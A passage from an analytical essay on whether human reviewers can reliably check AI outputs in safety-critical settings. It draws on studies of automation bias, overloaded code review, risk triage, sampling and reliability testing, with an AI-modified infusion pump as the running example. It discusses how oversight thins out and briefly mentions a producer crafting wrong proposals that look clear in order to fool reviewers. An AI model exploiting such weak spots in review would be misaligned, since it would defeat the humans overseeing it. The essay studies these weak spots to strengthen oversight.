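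Part of the 12.2-point gain also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The group that saw the reasoning stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted for this. Its advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but that excludes many of the cases where the format could have mattered. GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format, so the last column depends heavily on which cases those were.

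Other research is less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often did no better, or did worse, on their next attempt at the diagnosis than on their first. Seeing the model's reasoning before another attempt did not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), likewise reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

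An explanation probably helps most when it makes a claim the reviewer can check. If the infusion pump's agent wrote that "no user presses the same key twice within half a second", a nurse could immediately refute it, but a paragraph about improved keypad reliability would give the nurse nothing to test.

### Reviewers with no AI to defer to

People miss many errors even when no machine is involved. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial among reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. One group attended a workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a third had no training. The researchers' later paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (2008), gives a count of the errors these reviewers found.

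The trial involved 607 reviewers and three test papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. The error they caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. In other studies of this kind, no reviewer found every planted error and some found none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*.

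These figures are a rough baseline for expert reading. A journal reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven, so reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report. On the other hand, a paper with nine errors gives a reviewer nine chances to stop it. If each error had an independent 30% chance of discovery, only about 4% of reviewers would miss all nine. At the same rate, 70% of reviewers would miss the fault in a pump update with a single dangerous fault.

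### Why reviewers miss errors

The experiments isolate automation bias better than any other cause. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided. Some of this effect may come from a general tendency to follow advice, whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

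Errors are also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. The researchers planted errors in 30% of the test suggestions in the mammogram study and in half of the cases in Pakistan. If 1% of the pump agent's proposals are dangerous, a reviewer may approve a hundred in a row without seeing a dangerous one, and so come to expect the next to be safe. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors than they did in the experiments. The experiments cannot confirm this, because none compared rare errors with common ones.

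Rare or scattered failures are also hard to recognise as a pattern. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays showed that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out either figure.

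Fluent writing may make errors harder for reviewers to catch, as it could have done with the false leakage limit in the Idaho nuclear draft. Doctors may well take smooth prose as a sign of confidence, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Time pressure could plausibly cause reviewers to miss errors, but these experiments provide little evidence that it does. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, but the researchers did not vary the limit, so its effect is unknown. Spitzer's radiologists had no upper time limit and still repeated many of the AI's mistakes, so extra time is not enough to ensure a good review, though it may be necessary.

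A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors if the output is hard to check. According to Liu and colleagues, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but confirming a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

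*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Poor tools can make checking take longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that a reviewer may seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge the work. An engineer with the pump's keypad on the desk can find the lost zero in a minute, but one with only the four changed lines of code has to imagine how a nurse would type.

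### Which remedies have evidence

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. The ScreenTrustCAD trial of breast screening withheld the AI's results from the two radiologists who read each mammogram. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. The gain may come largely from having a third opinion, which is more valuable if it has not already influenced the other two.

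Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still defer to it afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who judged mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A written record of the first judgement lets somebody else see when the reviewer deferred and ask why.

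Judging before seeing the AI's answer may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A settled opinion makes a doctor harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. For a safety-critical proposal, being harder to mislead probably matters more, at least when the reviewer is skilled enough to reach a sound opinion alone.

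The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides direct evidence that making doubtful answers easier to spot helps reviewers. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

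The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models. Its value in practice would depend on how often those models miss the same errors. The trial does show that a small change to the screen can improve a review without longer hours or more staff.

The evidence that personal accountability helps is much weaker. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions, but the mammogram experiment did not test this. Sánchez endorses a related proposal, that clinicians should record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the machine made it. These records would at least show whether anyone had thought about the case. Sign-off also relies partly on accountability. An engineer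 who must answer for a pump update has a motive to examine it, but that motive will not help if the documents don't show the fault.

Both training courses in the BMJ trial improved error detection only slightly, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similarly cautious conclusion from ten studies of reviewer training. The physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after their 20-hour course, but they had all taken it, so we can't tell from the trial whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. We also can't judge the value of years of practice from the effects of short general courses. Experience clearly helped in both the mammogram and the aneurysm studies.

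### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from raising more false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

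The detection rates count two kinds of cancer: those found at screening, and *interval cancers*, which appear before the next screening. Sánchez gives the figures for each 1,000 women:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional 1.4 cancers found at screening. The fall in interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 and could be chance. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, and the trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that AI support generally makes reviewers worse. Sánchez also reports a gain in colonoscopy. Doctors using live AI marks found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without the marks.

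The Swedish result and the planted-error experiments are compatible, because a reader can do better on average with AI and still do worse when the AI is wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases, the radiologist's average with AI rises to 87.5%, and it stays above 75% as long as the advice is wrong in fewer than 30% of cases. A hospital would welcome that average, but it would not reassure a pump manufacturer if the 5% contained the faults that could kill someone.

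In the Swedish trial, radiologists also read the original mammograms themselves, with AI support in searching for cancer, rather than checking a finished answer. The AI scored each examination for risk. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two. The AI's mistakes could still do harm, since a cancer with a low score had one reader instead of two. The trial measured how well this whole arrangement worked and did not isolate how often radiologists corrected the AI.

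In a comparable arrangement for the pump, an AI would rank the code changes by risk and flag suspicious lines, and at least one engineer would examine every change and try it on a real keypad. An engineer who receives the agent's finished change with a summary and an approval button is in a position closer to that of Dratsch's radiologists.

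## What happens when there are too many outputs to review?

Even a skilled reviewer needs time to look for errors, and AI agents can use up that time quickly. Suppose a software reviewer at the pump manufacturer can handle ten changes a day on average. If the agents submit eight a day, at random moments, each change takes about half a day to get through review, including the wait. At 9.5 a day, each one takes two days. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by two changes every day.

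The first two figures come from a standard formula for queues:

average time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

| Changes arriving each day | Average time to a decision | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | keeps growing | grows by 2 a day |

The formula assumes a single reviewer, changes that arrive independently, and reviews that vary widely in length. Delay rises steeply near full capacity because a reviewer's idle time on a quiet day can't be used to handle a rush later. By this formula, using 95% of a reviewer's time leads to four times the delay of using 80%.

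If 12 changes arrive each day and the reviewer can check 10, 40 are waiting after 20 working days, and a new arrival waits four days for review. The manufacturer can hire reviewers, submit fewer changes or accept the delay. The reviewer can also work faster without anyone's approval, reviewing all 12 in an eight-hour day by cutting the time spent on each from 48 minutes to 40.

### A company that doubled its output

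In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code that is reviewed before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software, so its mistakes are unlikely to injure anyone.

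The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer would have needed roughly three and a half times as long to read everything with the same care as before.

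| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the work probably did not give all of it the same attention. Still, approval without comment does not prove that nobody read the code, since a small, sound change may not need any.

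At the peak of the company's delays in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first draft to merging. That threshold then fell overall, but among pull requests that drew a human comment it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by sending work around careful human review, and that the review itself got no faster.

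### What flat revert rates show about safety

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly during the surge. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because reverts should have risen if thinner review had let through many bugs that broke the product quickly.

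The result is much weaker evidence about safety. A steady rate on a growing volume still means more failures, and the number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level. People also revert a change only if they notice a fault in it. If a pump's keypad sometimes drops a zero, nurses may see a patient respond poorly to a drug, and months could pass before anyone connects this with the keypad.

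An increase in rare, dangerous faults can also be too small to notice in the total number of reverts. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its 50,000 changes, or 1,000, for all kinds of reasons. If the number of dangerous faults triples from five to 15, and the company finds and reverts every one, the total rises to only 1,010. He et al. themselves warn that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

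### Reviews in public repositories

Evidence from public code is more mixed, partly because the answer depends on how researchers count. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026, in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human review fell most for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Other people reviewed about half of these accounts' merged work in early 2024, but 19.8% in June 2026. The same accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

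Someone who merges that much is probably running scripts or many agents at once, but Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and did not establish whether AI wrote the code. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the review rate for these accounts stayed near 40%. Much of the fall to 19.8% therefore came from a change in which repositories the accounts worked in.

For everyone else, pull requests with traces of AI use received human review less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This comparison counts every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories dominate it. When the researchers weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026 the weighted review rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without. The weighted figure describes the project a typical contributor works in, while the unweighted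 one is better for estimating how much AI-written code nobody else has reviewed.

Human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. This is partly because pull requests got longer. The published figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without AI traces grew by about 65%, while comments on each one fell by about a quarter.

Reviewers may also become more lenient as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a longer queue. Approval of human-written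 code in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient generally.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since they had no direct measure of code quality. They interpret the drop in comments as reduced effort, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up that draws on the same collection of pull requests, reports that approval rose with a reviewer's experience of agents and hardly at all with the calendar date. That counts somewhat against better agents as the explanation, although the effects of experience and time are hard to separate because every reviewer gains experience as time passes.

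By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written code was 21.5%. The paper found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Safety-critical work needs an independent check, so the developer has to count as the author there.

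### How overload produces nominal review

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the condition for genuine review as an inequality:

number of items × time each one needs ≤ time the reviewers have

When outputs need more review time than reviewers have, reviewers must skip some items or give each less time than it needs. Managers and customers notice a delay immediately, but a hurried approval leaves the same record as a careful one. The law or company rules may still require a person to sign off on every item, so reviewers keep signing even as they check less.

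Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides evidence that review time matters. Examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners have to find and explain a reason to reject an application, so approving it is quicker when they are under pressure. Approval is also the quicker choice for an engineer with a full queue of code changes.

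Fatigue makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals the problem.

The decline may not show up in an organisation's own records, because they contain only the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers at the pump manufacturer catch eight of the year's ten dangerous proposals. If the agents then double their output, including 20 dangerous proposals, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40% of those, they still catch eight. The safety report shows the same number as before, but 12 dangerous proposals get through instead of two.

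Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that doubling the review staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the load keeps growing by 30% a year. Nobody can know whether that growth will continue, but the company that He and colleagues studied fell behind within a year. AI checkers and automated tests could add capacity faster than hiring, to the extent that people can rely on them.

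### Checking a random sample

Reviewers who cannot check everything could check a random sample carefully. The chance that the sample contains at least one dangerous output is:

1 − (1 − share that are dangerous)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of outputs are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. A team that checks 300 outputs and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about whether the rest are safe.

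To be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below some value *p*, the team needs a sample so large that a clean result would have only a 5% chance if the share really were *p*. The required number of checks, *n*, follows in three steps:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For a share of 0.1%, it requires about 3,000 checks with no dangerous outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule to 140 AI-written financial briefs that contained no errors, which puts the error rate below 2.1% at the same level of confidence.

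The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every dangerous output they examine. If 0.1% of outputs are dangerous and reviewers catch only 60% of those, 0.06% of checks will produce a finding, so the team needs 3 ÷ 0.0006, or about 5,000, clean checks. If they catch about 30%, as the BMJ's reviewers did, the team needs about 10,000. The team therefore has to measure its reviewers' detection rate first.

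Small samples work much better for common problems. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to test whether staff understand AI-written work. They calculate that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing a failure that affects a quarter of that work. A manufacturer could use samples of that size to find out whether its reviewers have stopped reading the outputs.

A clean sample puts a limit on the rate of dangerous outputs, but it does not remove any from the outputs nobody checked. Suppose the agents produce 100,000 outputs in a year and the team finds no fault in a random 3,000. There could still be almost 100 dangerous outputs among the other 97,000, and one could be a software update that reaches every pump in a hospital. The limit also applies only to the process that produced the sample. If the manufacturer switches to a new AI model or gives its agents a different kind of task, it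 has to check a new sample.

### Sorting by risk

A team can use its time better by reading the riskiest proposals first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on a large scale. Code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. The company built a system, RADAR, that lets some changes into the code without a person reading them first.

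RADAR always sends certain changes to people, including those that affect code covered by financial-reporting law. For most other changes, a machine-learning model estimates how likely each one is to cause an incident, an AI reviewer reads it, and automated checks run. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human. RADAR has processed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000.

To illustrate the risk score, Adams and colleagues give a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose the pump manufacturer had a score that good and 10,000 changes, ten of them dangerous. The flagged 1,000 would contain six dangerous changes. If reviewers detect 80% of the dangerous changes they read, the results would be:

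| What people read | Changes read | Dangerous changes caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 8 | 2 |
| The 10% with the highest risk scores | 1,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

For the same amount of reading, sorting catches six times as many dangerous changes as random selection. But reviewers still miss more than half, mostly because four of the ten are among the 9,000 changes that the score ranked low. Checking a sample of the low-ranked changes would not help much, because reviewers would have to read more than half of the 9,000 to have a 95% chance of encountering even one of those four.

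A score built from past incidents may also fail on a new kind of mistake. A model trained on server crashes could easily rate the agent's half-second rule as harmless. For safety-critical work, it is safer to sort changes first by how much harm a failure could do, and to have a person review every change that can affect a dose, however low its score.

Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at one-third the rate. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these should cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reads them. Adams and colleagues do not present the comparison as proof of cause and effect. They also describe how Meta limits the damage from a wrong score. Meta gives each approved type of automated AI change a daily limit, from ten to 2,000 changes, and requires a clean record over the previous 60 days.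 People can still reject an automated change during a delay before it enters the code.

### When it pays to check everything

Whether to check everything depends on what a check costs and what an escaped error costs. Lijo gives an example in which an AI system drafts a brief containing nine financial figures. Checking a figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. Checking every brief pays if:

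share of briefs with an error × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

Skipping the check saves 27 minutes per brief, and each missed error loses 600, so the break-even error rate is 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If 10% of the briefs contain an error, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes per brief, while at 1% the average loss is six minutes.

This calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only 60% of them, the break-even point rises to 27 ÷ (0.6 × 600), or 7.5%. Following the rule literally would then mean checking less because reviewers miss more errors. Where lives are at stake, a better response is to improve the check.

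The break-even point is much lower for safety-critical work. Suppose reviewing a pump change costs $2,000, and missing a dangerous one costs $20 million in injuries, recalls and lawsuits. Checking every change then pays for itself if more than one in 10,000 is dangerous. A higher figure for the harm would strengthen the case for checking, though some people would object to putting any price on a death.

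A manufacturer that wants to stop checking must also show that its error rate is below the break-even point. By the rule of three, this would take about 67 checks that find no errors for Lijo's briefs, and 30,000 for the pump changes. The 67 checks take about 1,800 minutes, three times the time lost to one escaped error. The 30,000 reviews cost $60 million, three times the cost of one escaped error. The ratio is the same whatever the stakes, provided the checks catch every error. Few medical device makers will ever have 30,000 comparable changes to check, so statistical grounds for stopping will be rare.

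Guessing the error rate can waste more time than it saves. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, so the result may not carry over to people. In one set of 40 briefs, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the final briefs. The same reviewer let no errors through when its instructions gave the true rate. Based on the example's time estimates, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to a loss of 135 minutes later.

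### Limiting what may be submitted

When it would be unsafe to have more items than reviewers can handle, an organisation can limit how many are submitted. Naito proposes this for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit work and AI has made submissions easy to produce. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month.

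Under Naito's proposal, an institution would fix the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. Software would estimate the burden of each submission from countable features, such as pages, claims and references, without judging the quality of the content. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of all three would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Submissions with high scores, and those beyond a person's normal allowance, would take a slower route, where a person with a verified identity would have to wait for each submission separately. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because a wealthy applicant could just pay the fee.

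A cap on hours protects the time available for each review, but it cannot prevent a backlog. If submissions keep growing, the institution must either admit a smaller share of them or let the wait lengthen. Applicants will also adapt, as they did when the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims. They filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed values, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. That advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the scheme's effect wears off within about six years.

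The pump manufacturer has an easier problem because it controls its own agents. It can let them submit eight changes a day to a reviewer who can handle ten, and stop them when the queue reaches a set length. The daily limit should cover review hours as well as the number of changes, or engineers may combine several changes into one large one. He et al. also advise companies that set output targets to set targets for how much output is reviewed and how thoroughly.

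Limits also create a safety risk, because some of the waiting changes are repairs. If reviewers take everything in order of arrival, as Naito proposes, a fix for a pump that delivers the wrong dose could wait behind a dozen cosmetic changes while nurses keep using the faulty version. The manufacturer would need to reserve some review time for urgent repairs and give each one a full review.

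## What happens when an output is too complex to follow?

Limiting submissions gives reviewers enough time, but extra time won't help with a proposal nobody can follow. Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent replaces its half-second rule with a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. The network learns each nurse's typing rhythm and uses it to identify which keystrokes were deliberate. It consists of a million numbers, and no engineer can predict what the pump will do from reading them.

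People who expect human vetting to keep up with AI often assume that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The assumption that a solution is easier to check than to find comes partly from computer science. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a couple of minutes. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true, some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

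John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, since the program can just print a word and stop, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

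Critics replied that a reviewer needs to judge only the program in hand. An engineer who asks for a program that halts and receives one that is too hard to follow can send it back and ask for something plainer. But a reviewer has no such reason to send back a proposal that looks clear and is wrong, and a producer trying to fool the reviewer would look for such proposals. The critics answered that someone else could point out the flaw, and that people can usually confirm a flaw once they see it. Researchers who have AI systems debate each other's work rely on the same idea.

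*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some experimental support for the original assumption. Three AI models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so the result is weaker evidence about checking than it seems.

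In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to how easy it is to verify solutions. On Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, so people can delegate hard work to AI, including much of the work of making AI safe. Wentworth thinks buyers routinely fail at this kind of checking. If you research almost any object in your home, such as a refrigerator or a desk chair, you will usually find flaws you hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

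One participant replied that people still benefit enormously from buying things they could not make. Delegation is worthwhile whenever evaluating the work takes less effort than doing it to the same standard, even if the result has flaws. Another participant thought that a good reviewer would ask for an explanation of anything hard to follow, so the dangerous errors would be the rarer ones in parts the reviewer felt sure about.

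Other examples in the discussion support Wentworth's position. A customer who receives a large block of code from a contractor could try to prove it correct, but stating precisely what the code should do may take as much work as writing the code. And if 100 workers each make one part of a machine that fails on its only launch, the worker who made a backup connector may never find out whether the connector was good.

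Much of the disagreement depends on which property someone has to check. A tester can confirm within a minute that the pump's key bounce has gone. But the claim that no nurse will ever lose a typed digit covers every nurse, keypad and sequence of keys, so testing can refute it with one failure but can never prove it. If a refrigerator has an unnoticed flaw, the owner usually loses some money or comfort, and delegation is still worthwhile. An unnoticed flaw in a pump could kill a patient, so the optimism that Wentworth attributes to Christiano is much less convincing for safety-critical proposals.

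### Four ways to check a proposal

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how the effort needed to check a solution, compared with producing it, varies widely between tasks. A crossword is far easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. With an answer key or a good set of tests prepared in advance, a reviewer can check many solutions quickly.

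Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though any user can quickly see whether it works. But a user can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a study in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a similar question about AI safety research, to work out which parts people could hand over to AI. Research that aims to improve a single number is easy to judge. Researchers in sciences such as physics and biology can use experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. People working in philosophy or long-range forecasting can often only think and argue, and disagreements persist.

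Together, these accounts suggest four ways to check a proposal:

| Way of checking | A question it could answer about the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | Does one press register as one digit? | Covers only the cases that someone tries |
| Formal argument | Can the software ever command a rate above the set maximum? | Covers only what the specification states |
| Long experience | Does the pump fail less than once in a million hours? | Takes years, and patients bear the risk meanwhile |
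| Expert judgement | Is a rare underdose an acceptable price for fewer overdoses? | Experts may disagree, with no result to settle it |

Most safety-critical proposals need more than one of these. The typing network would be easy to test on a few nurses, but making a formal argument about it would be much harder. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact mathematical methods become impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, the simple units that make up a network. The manufacturer would have to rely mainly on testing and experience.

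### How much testing would a very rare failure need?

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this target is reasonable in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

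By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit running day and night, or about 34 years with 10,000 units.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten.

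Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test does justify. For someone with no other information about the software:

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = hours already passed without failure ÷ (hours already passed + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure requires a billion such hours first, or strong evidence from another source.

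Fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

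Faster testing can help with software that receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could reach their target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time.

Nurses use a pump's keypad only a few dozen times a day, so the keypad is a better candidate. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the pump misreads fewer than one dose entry in a billion. It would need 3 billion simulated entries without an error, which would take 100 computers about five weeks at ten entries a second each. The result would depend on whether the simulated nurses type like real ones. If they never tap zero twice within half a second, the agent's original half-second rule could pass all 3 billion tests.

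Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that checks the answers.

An organisation can also judge a proposal by the record of whoever produced it. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation, and it becomes more important as the proposal itself becomes harder to judge. But a good record supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at:

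(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

An agent with 100 good changes and no bad ones would have about a 99% chance of getting the next one right. A 1% chance of error is far too high for a change that could kill someone. This estimate also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Aviation software nevertheless has an excellent safety record. Levy and Perl report no commercial aircraft crash attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the family of standards that includes DO-178C. This is good evidence that careful engineering works, but it took decades of flying to collect. A manufacturer could not cite that record as evidence for a typing network, which an AI agent designed in a different way for a different machine.

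### Does full checking cancel the time saved?

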